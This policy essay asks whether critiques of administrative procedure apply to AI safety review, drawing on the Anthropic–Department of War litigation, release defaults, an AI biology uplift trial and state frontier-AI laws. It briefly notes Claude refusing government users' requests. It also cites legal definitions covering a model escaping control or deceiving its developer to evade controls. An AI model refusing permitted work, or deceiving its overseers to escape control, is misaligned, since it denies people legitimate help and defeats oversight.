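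The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and had given Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, and offered to help the department switch suppliers.

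On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government keep a supplier out of its systems on security grounds. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

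The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. It sued in California over the department's use of a military purchasing law. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed a second case there. In both cases, it argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair process, exceeded its authority under the statutes and acted arbitrarily.

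On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A month later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | It concerns sabotage by an "adversary." | It concerns sabotage or manipulation by "any person." |
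| Supply chain risk | Anthropic does not meet the definition. | Anthropic meets it, and its motives do not matter. |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing it. | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterward were enough. |
| Evidence | The department's reasons were arbitrary. | The department had ample support. |

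The difference between the statutes may explain why the courts disagreed about the definition, but not why they disagreed about free speech and fair process. The courts also saw the evidence differently. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. In her order, Lin described a refusal of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and wrote that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The government also conceded before her that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

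At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao used the same phrase in the department's favor, calling the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Uncertainty about how a model will behave can be a reason to exclude it, but that reason applies equally to every other company's models. The judges' better argument was that Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential.

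Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her view that Congress aimed the 2018 act at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk by openly enforcing contract terms that the department thinks are too restrictive.

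On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, her ruling also covers final orders by eight other agencies to stop using the company's products.

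The California case is good evidence for making the government disclose its reasons. The department's entire justification for three actions was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the actions. Lin compared the memorandum with what the officials had done at the time. They had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, then called the company a threat days later, and kept negotiating for a contract afterward. She concluded that they wanted to make an example of a critic.

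It is weaker evidence for hard-look review as a whole. The free speech claim rests on the Constitution, so it would survive even if Congress followed Bagley's advice and cut back review of agency reasoning. The D.C. case shows how little review may achieve once officials invoke national security, since the judges said the subject called for more deference. Both cases were about whom the government buys from, so neither court had to decide whether the public should have access to a model, a question the Commerce Department in effect decided when it imposed export controls in June.

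### Remedies between full review and none

A court that finds a mistake doesn't have to cancel the decision. Bagley has argued since 2017 that canceling decisions automatically is wasteful. The APA requires judges to consider whether an error did any harm. In California, the Defense Department admitted to procedural errors, and Lin held them against it only after finding that they had mattered.

Judges could also be more lenient about brief explanations. Patricia Wald, a former D.C. Circuit judge, suggested letting government lawyers fill small gaps in an agency's reasons instead of sending the decision back. That would save time when an agency acted sensibly but wrote too little, but it would be risky in a case like Anthropic's, where the main question was whether officials had invented their reasons after the decision.

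A judge can also return a flawed rule to the agency but leave it in force while the agency corrects it, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. Under a test the D.C. Circuit set out in 1993, judges weigh the seriousness of the flaw against the disruption that canceling the rule would cause. Remand without vacatur would suit the breach-reporting rule well. If the agency had failed to answer an important comment about costs, companies could keep reporting breaches while it wrote an answer. The agency would have little reason to hurry, though, so the judge might need to set a deadline.

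The same remedy could be very unfair to a developer whose model the agency has blocked. A model may stay at the frontier for only a few months, so the agency could lose in court and still keep the model off the market for most of its useful life while it spends half a year improving its explanation. Canceling the order, however, is dangerous if the agency was right about the risk. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the agency can stop access once it has corrected its mistake, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. A judge therefore has more reason to leave a flawed order in force when the developer plans to publish the weights.

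A court order can also be narrow. Judge Lin first blocked the government's actions in March, months before her final ruling. Her order restored the situation as it stood on February 27 but left the Defense Department free to switch to another AI company by lawful means (Lin, 2026). A judge who overturned an agency's block on a frontier model could similarly leave the agency free to test the model again and issue a better-supported order.

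Congress can speed up review by limiting where and when companies may sue. The 2018 supply chain act sends every challenge to one court and gives companies sixty days to file. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the lawsuit, then put the case on a fast schedule. It still took 200 days to rule, long enough for a developer that releases a model every two months to release three more. For a blocked model, the early ruling on whether the block stays in force during the lawsuit may matter more than the final judgment.

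## Does the argument count against AI safety review?

A developer whose blocked model goes out of date during a lawsuit has good reason to complain about procedure. Several writers on AI policy go further and turn the general case against procedure into a case against regulating AI. In its plainest form, the inference is:

1. Required procedures weaken action.
2. AI safety review is a required procedure.
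3. Lawmakers should therefore cut AI safety review.

### Whose procedure, and whose action

The two premises use "procedure" in different senses. In Bagley's argument, procedure binds an agency and hinders government action, whereas in a safety review the developer usually does much of the work, and the process may hinder the release of a product.

One of the premises fails once "procedure" has the same meaning in both. If it means a step that binds an agency, the first premise is Bagley's, but the second is false of most safety review. If it means a step that binds anyone, the second premise is true wherever a law requires review, but Bagley's evidence no longer supports the first, because OIRA's backlog and the wetlands rule show only how procedure affects agencies. Someone would have to show separately that testing duties do more harm than good.

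The word "required" also doesn't fit the federal government's testing agreements with developers, which are voluntary. They impose no duty that Congress could cut, although some states have imposed duties on frontier developers.

The inference also requires a premise about which actions are worth making easier. Bagley gives one for agency action, since he wants agencies to be strong enough to protect people from "the predations of private corporations." An opponent of safety review would have to argue that releasing AI models quickly is worthwhile too. Plenty of people would accept that, since a model awaiting release can't help anyone find a drug or repair software. But that is a claim about the value of AI, and nothing in administrative law establishes it.

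Bagley's 2019 remark about AI suggests that his argument doesn't count against safety review. He listed AI with drones, social media and algorithmic trading among technologies whose risks to health, welfare and privacy people barely understood how to handle. He wrote that because the world changes so fast, a government biased toward inaction will respond too slowly to new risks. AI was therefore one of his reasons to free agencies from procedure so that they could regulate. But he mentioned it only as one item in a list, three years before ChatGPT, so the remark doesn't show what he would think of any particular safety test.

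Bagley's article gives the inference some support. He compares the buildup of procedure in agencies to the familiar complaint about rules on industry, that no single rule is especially objectionable but together they frustrate action. An AI company facing dozens of state laws could make the same complaint. But Bagley's point was that politicians worry about the burden on industry and not the burden on agencies. The Obama administration searched for rules that burdened business too much, and President Trump ordered agencies in 2017 to withdraw two old rules for each new one, but neither party campaigned to relieve the agencies.

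People who want less business regulation have often supported adding procedures that agencies must follow. The Regulatory Accountability Act, a 2017 bill that Bagley criticizes, would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for high-impact rules and made it harder to issue guidance. Its Republican supporters hoped to help industry by slowing agencies down. Someone who wants less AI regulation has the same reason to favor slow agencies, and so to oppose Bagley's reforms.

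### Paperwork in place of safety

A better version of the inference relies on just one of Bagley's mechanisms, which isn't specific to government. If the law makes an organization prove that it followed certain steps, its staff will put their effort into producing that proof. This could happen in an AI company as easily as in an agency.

Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, describes how compliance with a federal information security law leaves software less secure. The law lists about 300 "controls" and expects software teams to choose those that fit their project. In practice, she writes, teams routinely have to implement all of them, because the managers who must sign off can't judge which controls matter, and a compliance officer risks blame for a missing control but not for wasted months. The extra work takes time away from testing.

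Pahlka is writing only about government, but her explanation depends on distant managers and uneven blame, which large companies also have. A company that loses sales during a delay does have a stronger reason than a government agency to resist pointless work.

Companies also have a lot of control over what their paperwork shows. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst points out that an assessment relies on expertise and information that only the system's creators have. Firms will inevitably have some discretion in how they carry it out, and the scheme needs their cooperation. A developer could pick tests its model is likely to pass, or describe a worrying result in mild language.

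*Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, from policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares a bank with a dentist. The bank wants a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Ball grants that an assessment may be sensible here, because the bank knows what the model is for and has reason to suspect bias in its old lending data. In his imagined dentist example, the dentist asks a general-purpose model for help with invoices, and within a minute it has automated most of the office's paperwork and drawn up a new pricing scheme. A law like Colorado's original one would probably require the dentist to write an assessment stating the system's intended uses, but the dentist needs to use the system to find out what those are.

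A reader commented under the article that a dentist who doesn't understand a system shouldn't rebuild a business around it. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Ball's complaint about the order of events, because people learn what a general-purpose model is good for by trying it, often on small things.

The dentist, however, is a customer, and the law in the example is about discrimination. In a frontier safety review, the developer answers different questions, such as whether its model can help a stranger break into a computer network. Ball is a severe critic of AI paperwork, but he still wants developers to have some duties. In Hyperdimensional's *Here's What I Think We Should Do*, he argues that government's first job is to make sure the frontier labs meet a basic standard of transparency.

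A test can also produce unwelcome information, which a form usually can't. If a model breaks into a simulated network during a test, evaluators learn that it can, however the company words its report. Some internal company procedures also protect against risks that testing a finished model would miss, such as a disloyal employee. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities, such as how it handles secret algorithms or watches for insiders who might sabotage critical systems.

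The paperwork argument is effective against duties that produce only a document, but much weaker against tests whose results someone will act on.

### When a release needs approval

Bagley's premises apply more directly when a developer needs the government's permission to release a model. The agency's studies, internal sign-offs and preparations for a lawsuit then delay the company as well as the agency, so this version of the inference does not rely on an equivocation.

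In 2026, officials were considering requiring approval for AI models before release. *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, reports that some in the Trump administration wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug." A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Loesel (2026) wrote *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, in response to news that the White House might have several agencies review models before release. He warned of a "bureaucratic bottleneck that slows innovation and invites political capture."

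Pahlka's account of how government launches its own software suggests why approvals would be slow. Every layer of managers has to agree, so a single refusal can stop a project. An official who approved a model that someone later used to attack a hospital could expect a congressional hearing. If the official delayed a harmless model, few people would notice what the public lost.

Who a slow agency affects, and how much, depends on the release default, which is what the law allows until the agency decides. Suppose a developer submits a finished model to an agency that can block its release. A quick agency would decide in 20 days and a slow one in 300. The law might let the developer release the model unless the agency blocks it, or forbid release until the agency approves it.

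| | Agency needs 20 days | Agency needs 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless stopped | A dangerous model is on the market for 20 days. A safe one does not wait. | A dangerous model is on the market for 300 days. A safe one does not wait. |
| No release until approved | A dangerous model never reaches the market. A safe one waits 20 days. | A dangerous model never reaches the market. A safe one waits 300 days. |

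The same 300 days expose the public under one default and hold back the product under the other.

Suppose that one model in twenty is dangerous enough to block and that the agency always judges correctly. With the slow agency, "release unless stopped" leaves one dangerous model on the market for 300 days. "No release until approved" prevents that but delays 19 safe models by 300 days each, a total of 5,700 days of lost use. With the quick agency, the dangerous model is on the market for 20 days under the first rule, and the safe models lose a total of 380 days of use under the second.

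A faster agency reduces the harm by a factor of fifteen under either default, so its speed doesn't determine which default is better. Requiring approval is better if a day with a dangerous model on the market does more than 19 times as much harm as a day without a safe one. That threshold is the same for both agencies, but it depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 200 were dangerous, the threshold would be 199 times.

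In practice, some days of delay or exposure do more harm than others, and this can change which default is better. If attackers need a month to learn how to misuse a new model, a 20-day review prevents most of the harm even when the model is already out, which favors "release unless stopped." If the developer publishes the model's weights, the danger continues after the agency's order, which favors approval first. New models appear so often that a 300-day review would give customers an outdated product under approval first, while under "release unless stopped" the agency would block a model that many customers had already replaced.

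The default also changes who gains from procedure. Bagley argues that procedure favors inaction, which helps people who want less regulation. Both claims hold under "release unless stopped," because the product stays on sale while the agency works through its steps. Under "no release until approved," inaction keeps the product off the market, so an agency that never reached a decision would in effect ban it. Developers would then want Bagley's reforms, and people who fear AI might defend long comment periods.

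A deadline can combine the default of barring release until the agency approves with the default of allowing it until the agency objects. If the law lets a developer release its model on day 20 unless the agency has blocked it, an agency that takes 300 days to decide delays the model for 20 days and leaves the public exposed to its risks for the other 280.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law, proposes a review of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, published a marked-up copy with criticisms. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most advanced models but could not block them, and a developer could release its model once the evaluation deadline passed. A slow agency could not delay a product for long, but an evaluation would protect the public only if the developer or someone else acted on it.

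The institute warns that the plan relies on measurements that don't exist yet, and that CAISI would develop them together with the companies it measures. The plan would also displace state AI laws. The institute points out that if Congress did that first, the state laws could disappear years before the federal system worked.

Loesel opposes requiring approval even from a fast agency, because he worries about power as well as delay. An administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions. He describes how China began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics. He fears that an American agency might start by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal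 policy. He would rather have developers voluntarily give CAISI access a few weeks before release.

This is a serious objection to approval, but it fits badly with Bagley's critique. Written reasons and court review are the usual protections against an official who abuses a licensing power, so if Congress created such a power, Loesel would have good reason to want more procedure around it.

### Who draws which conclusion

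Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues for less regulation by borrowing from the Abundance movement, which blames accumulated procedure for America's shortage of housing and infrastructure. In *From Paralysis to Progress*, written while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, he urges lawmakers to presume that such laws cause "procedure-induced paralysis." His examples are audits in a New York bill, reports in Colorado's original law and a proposed oversight body in Vermont.

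Frazier draws his comparisons from zoning hearings and environmental reviews, where a builder can't start until the government finishes. An audit or a report doesn't necessarily make an AI developer wait for permission, and an oversight body is an institution rather than a step in a process. His argument about compliance costs applies better to AI. He expects them to make small companies abandon projects, move away or sell themselves to larger rivals. That could well happen under a broad law, but it is less of a worry when a law covers only the largest developers. Frazier also doesn't reject all regulation; he wants federal leadership and rules that define measurable results.

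*America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, is more hostile. It blames the spread of AI impact assessments on officials, lobbyists, consultants and auditors, whom it calls "the immune system of the status quo." Its best point is that both federal guidance and state bills relied on NIST's voluntary risk framework, which is so broad that a critic can always find something a company left out. A piece in JOLT Digest, the online companion to a Harvard law and technology journal, is more hopeful. It presents skepticism of "excess proceduralism" as something people across the political spectrum can share, and describes an opening for faster AI progress.

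Other writers share the worry about weak government and conclude that it needs more capacity. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality*, "Instead of regulating or failing to regulate, governments can prepare to regulate." They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, build the ability to test models before release, and use legal definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative both to leaving AI alone and to restricting it until developers prove it safe.

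Their position is the closest of these to Bagley's 2019 remark, although they don't build on his work. Their main reason is that an agency takes years to build, while the need for it may become obvious only months before it has to act. They say the burden on companies would be negligible, which is believable for whistleblower protection but less so for the mandatory testing they also consider.

Pahlka cares more about capable staff than about the number of rules, and one of her stories bears directly on safety review. In 2017 a Pentagon technology team held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer rejected him because his résumé, full of the names of programming tools, didn't match the wording of the job description. Someone advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few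 years and try again. He got the job only after senior officials intervened repeatedly. An agency that tests frontier models needs people like Cable, so hiring rules like these, which bind the government, make AI safety review worse. Bagley's critique would count in favor of the review and against the hiring rules.

*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends both a stronger CAISI and more procedure. Under its proposal, the government would settle "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse." It argues that a recent government shutdown looked arbitrary because there was no documented process.

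California State Senator Scott Wiener criticizes procedure without concluding that the criticism applies to AI safety review. His office's *Senator Wiener, Assemblymember Wicks Applaud Governor Newsom's Support* promotes two bills to cut back the state's environmental reviews, which the office blames for delays and frivolous lawsuits against housing and childcare centers. His office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* promotes his law requiring the largest AI companies to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. These positions are consistent because environmental reviews can delay a building before work starts, while a duty to publish a protocol doesn't make a developer wait for a permit.

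### Zalnieriute's "procedural fetishism"

In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute uses almost the same phrase as Bagley for a different complaint. Writing about technology companies and governments that use AI, she uses it to mean an overemphasis on procedural safeguards and the assumption that transparency and due process can restrain the powerful. She thinks experts who spend their time designing audits and impact assessments are neglecting larger questions, such as whether a company should be allowed to collect certain data at all.

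Facebook's Oversight Board is one of her examples. The board reviews individual decisions rather than the company's overall policies, so people discuss how open Facebook is instead of whether its business is acceptable. Another is American privacy law, which has often let a company avoid liability by posting a policy that describes how it uses people's data. She also relies on Ari Waldman's research into how companies comply with privacy law, including the EU's strict data protection regulation. Waldman found that lawyers, engineers and compliance staff turned legal duties into checklists and training sessions while doing little to protect consumers. She adds that 26 studies of European and American privacy laws found no meaningful effect on people's privacy.

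She proposes limits on what companies may do. She wants bans on some uses of AI and an international treaty that binds companies directly. She would also have the largest companies taxed, broken up or run as public utilities. She gives the EU's AI Act some credit for prohibiting certain systems outright, but faults it for not addressing the mining, energy use and badly paid labor that AI depends on.

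Bagley and Zalnieriute both think that procedure tends to protect existing arrangements, and both doubt that it makes power legitimate. But Bagley objects to procedures that stop agencies from doing useful things, so he would remove legal constraints on agencies. Zalnieriute objects to procedures that barely restrict companies and governments, and she would add prohibitions for companies.

Bagley and Zalnieriute also disagree about how procedure affects the public. Bagley doubts that it does much to win acceptance. Zalnieriute cites research suggesting that people judge fairness more by the process than by the result, and this alarms her. If she is right, a published safety report could reassure people about a model that is still dangerous.

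Her evidence is strongest on privacy, where the law mostly let companies keep collecting data as long as they followed the required procedures. It has less force against a safety test that can prevent a release. It is also hard to show that procedures distract lawmakers from stronger measures, because nobody knows what lawmakers would have done otherwise. When Colorado dropped its impact assessments in 2026, it replaced them with notices and appeals, not bans.

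Zalnieriute's program would also need agencies. If the United States banned manipulative AI, for example, an agency would probably have to define "manipulative" in a rule. The agency would have to take comments on the definition and defend it in court against the companies it restricted, and these are procedures that Bagley wants to cut back.

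## What an outcome rule for frontier AI would have to measure

If paperwork is the problem, lawmakers could specify the result they want and let the company decide how to achieve it. Frazier wants AI rules of this kind, and they should appeal to anyone who shares Bagley's dislike of procedure, since a company would not have to document how it achieved the result. But a regulator can enforce such a rule only if it can tell whether the company achieved the result.

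### Four ways to regulate a meat plant

Ground beef can carry bacteria that make people ill. A rule that prescribes means would tell a packing plant what equipment to use, such as a certain kind of chiller. An outcome rule, also called a performance standard, would limit the bacteria in the finished meat and let the plant decide how to stay under the limit. A management-based rule would require the plant itself to plan for, document and manage the danger. Under liability after harm, a customer who falls ill can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the plant a reason to be careful without telling it in advance what to do.

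American meat plants are subject to a management-based rule, one of the main examples in *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). Federal inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told plants to list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. The department doesn't approve the plans beforehand, but it can read the records and take its own samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rule even if its plan looked fine.

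Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among the three kinds of rule depends mainly on whether the regulator can measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost, and on whether the firms resemble one another and change little over time. A regulator can find a good technology for a uniform, stable industry and require it everywhere, but in a varied or fast-changing industry the required technology will suit some firms badly and may soon be out of date.

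| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can measure the result | Prescribed means or an outcome rule | Outcome rule |
| The regulator can't measure the result | Prescribed means | Management-based rule |

The management-based rule has its place in the table partly because the other kinds of rule don't fit there. Coglianese and Lazer warn that it works only if the regulator can make firms consider the public's interests when they plan, and then carry out the plan even when that is expensive. They also note that liability alone is sometimes too weak, especially for problems such as pollution.

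### New Zealand's leaky buildings

An outcome rule can fail badly if the result takes years to appear. In January 1993, New Zealand replaced its detailed building standards with a code that set out how buildings should perform. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the purpose was to encourage innovation and efficiency. Many houses built under the code let in water, which rotted the timber inside their walls. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability and report that many people regard the episode as an example of how not to write performance-based rules.

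It is sensible to require that walls keep water out, but an official approving a new kind of wall had to predict whether it would still be dry in ten years. Builders could repeat a bad design many times before it first visibly failed. Insurance and lawsuits did not expose the main causes of failure in time either.

New Zealand still kept outcome rules in the regime that took over in 2004, which *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as more conservative but still performance-based. The case is therefore only weak evidence against outcome rules in general, but it argues strongly against relying on them when a regulator has to give approval long before it can measure the result.

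### Counting disasters

The leading AI developers build broadly similar models, but those models change over time, so a safeguard that suits this year's may not suit next year's. This favors an outcome rule over prescribing specific safeguards, provided that a regulator can measure the outcome.

A regulator can measure outcomes for some harms. For example, a chatbot answers so many medical questions that a regulator could sample the answers and estimate how often they are dangerous. But the state laws on frontier AI are about catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model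 that no human is meaningfully supervising, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a legislature decided that the chance of such a catastrophe must stay below 1 in 10,000 per model per year. One model in use for one year is a "model-year." If *p* is the yearly risk and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* model-years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below the limit, the regulator needs a clean record so long that models exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of producing it:

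(1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

With 50 frontier models in use, collecting 30,000 model-years would take 600 years. If one catastrophe happened during that time, the regulator would need about 47,000 model-years instead.

A shorter record proves almost nothing. Fifty models produce 500 model-years in a decade. If every model were exactly at the limit, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 95 percent, and if every model were ten times more dangerous than the law allowed, it would still be 61 percent. In practice the record would prove even less, because one new method of attack could affect many models at once and the safety of old models is poor evidence about new ones.

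Rarity also weakens liability. A developer with one model at ten times the limit would expect to be sued over a catastrophe once in a thousand years, which is unlikely to worry its managers much. The developer might also be unable to pay. The state laws count a developer as "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, while their property-damage threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion. Liability works better for smaller, more common harms.

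### What a capability test can settle

An outcome rule for catastrophes would therefore have to use a proxy that regulators can observe more often. Proxies can work very well. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without installing a detector at every plant. The usual proxy for AI is a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model can do something harmful or help a person do it. Nobody has shown that such tests track catastrophes anywhere near as closely as fuel use tracks carbon dioxide emissions.

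The best evidence on one of these tests concerns biology. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A regulator might have concluded from this result that anyone with a chatbot could now get expert-level help with virology.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other half had only the internet. For eight weeks everyone worked alone on tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence.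 The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished all three core tasks. In the chat logs, models often supplied wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. A novice may not know enough to notice such errors, which may help explain why the models' test scores did not carry over to these tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

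The models may still have helped. Among people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

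The range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines the predictions of experts and top-ranked forecasters, who had expected 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual success rate, a study would need about 500 participants, by the usual formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

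A state that banned any model that doubles a novice's chance of finishing the three core tasks would find this uncertainty hard to avoid. The AI group finished them 0.79 times as often as the internet group, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data don't rule out a doubling. The models would stay on the market if the state had to prove a violation, but not if the developers had to prove compliance. The burden of proof would decide the case, so the choice of release default matters under an outcome rule too.

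METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but time is a tighter constraint because developers released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. By late 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old, so the results can't establish how much help a current model would give.

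Even a perfectly timed trial would have covered only part of the danger. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified the DNA work. They caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since better tools and more practiced users could get more out of the same models. An experiment with novices also can't show how much AI helps a trained biologist or whether a model will evade its developer's control.

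A METR post by one of the researchers who worked on the trial explains that written tests used to be more useful. When models did worse than experts, a low score was good evidence that the risk was small. Models now beat experts on most of these biology tests, but a high score does not establish that the danger is real. The post proposes running quick tests on every model and a large trial perhaps twice a year to check what the quick tests mean. It limits this plan to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which rules out models with published weights.

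### What three state laws require

No state has tried to set an outcome rule for catastrophes. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became the model for laws in New York and Illinois. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended New York text, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarizes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. All three laws cover developers that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but most of the demanding duties apply only to "large" developers.

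| Duty | Type | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a model's risk below a set level | Outcome | None | None | None |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Document and conduct | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Publish a report on a new model | Document | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release |
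| Summarize risks from the developer's own use of its models | Report | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
| Report a critical safety incident | Report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Report | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor | Audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
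| File ownership and contact details | Document | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine for most violations | | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Each law centers on the framework, in which a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators, among other things. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. New York's wording is slightly tougher, since it requires a detailed description of how a developer "handles" each subject rather than how it "approaches" it, as in California.

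A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If the developer promises in its framework not to release a model that scores above a certain level on a test, that promise becomes enforceable, and the state has something close to an outcome rule. However, the developer chose that level and can change it without anyone's consent, although the laws require it to publish a significant change and a justification within 30 days.

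The incident reports give regulators less information about outcomes than one might expect. Under all three laws, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. The main exception to the need for actual harm is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Because disasters are rare, regulators probably learn most from near misses, and these definitions leave out many of them.

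New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate in the state without a current filing that names the company's owners and a contact. The state doesn't judge the model, as a licensing agency might. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The other fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. Before a 2026 amendment, described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Still, each violation can bring a separate fine, and a company may care about the bad publicity.

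Illinois requires more checking than the others. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether a developer is keeping its commitments. In Illinois, an auditor with expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer will look for material departures from the framework requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure toward outside verification. But the auditor verifies compliance, and a developer could comply fully with a weak framework.

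### Paperwork, or the best available substitute

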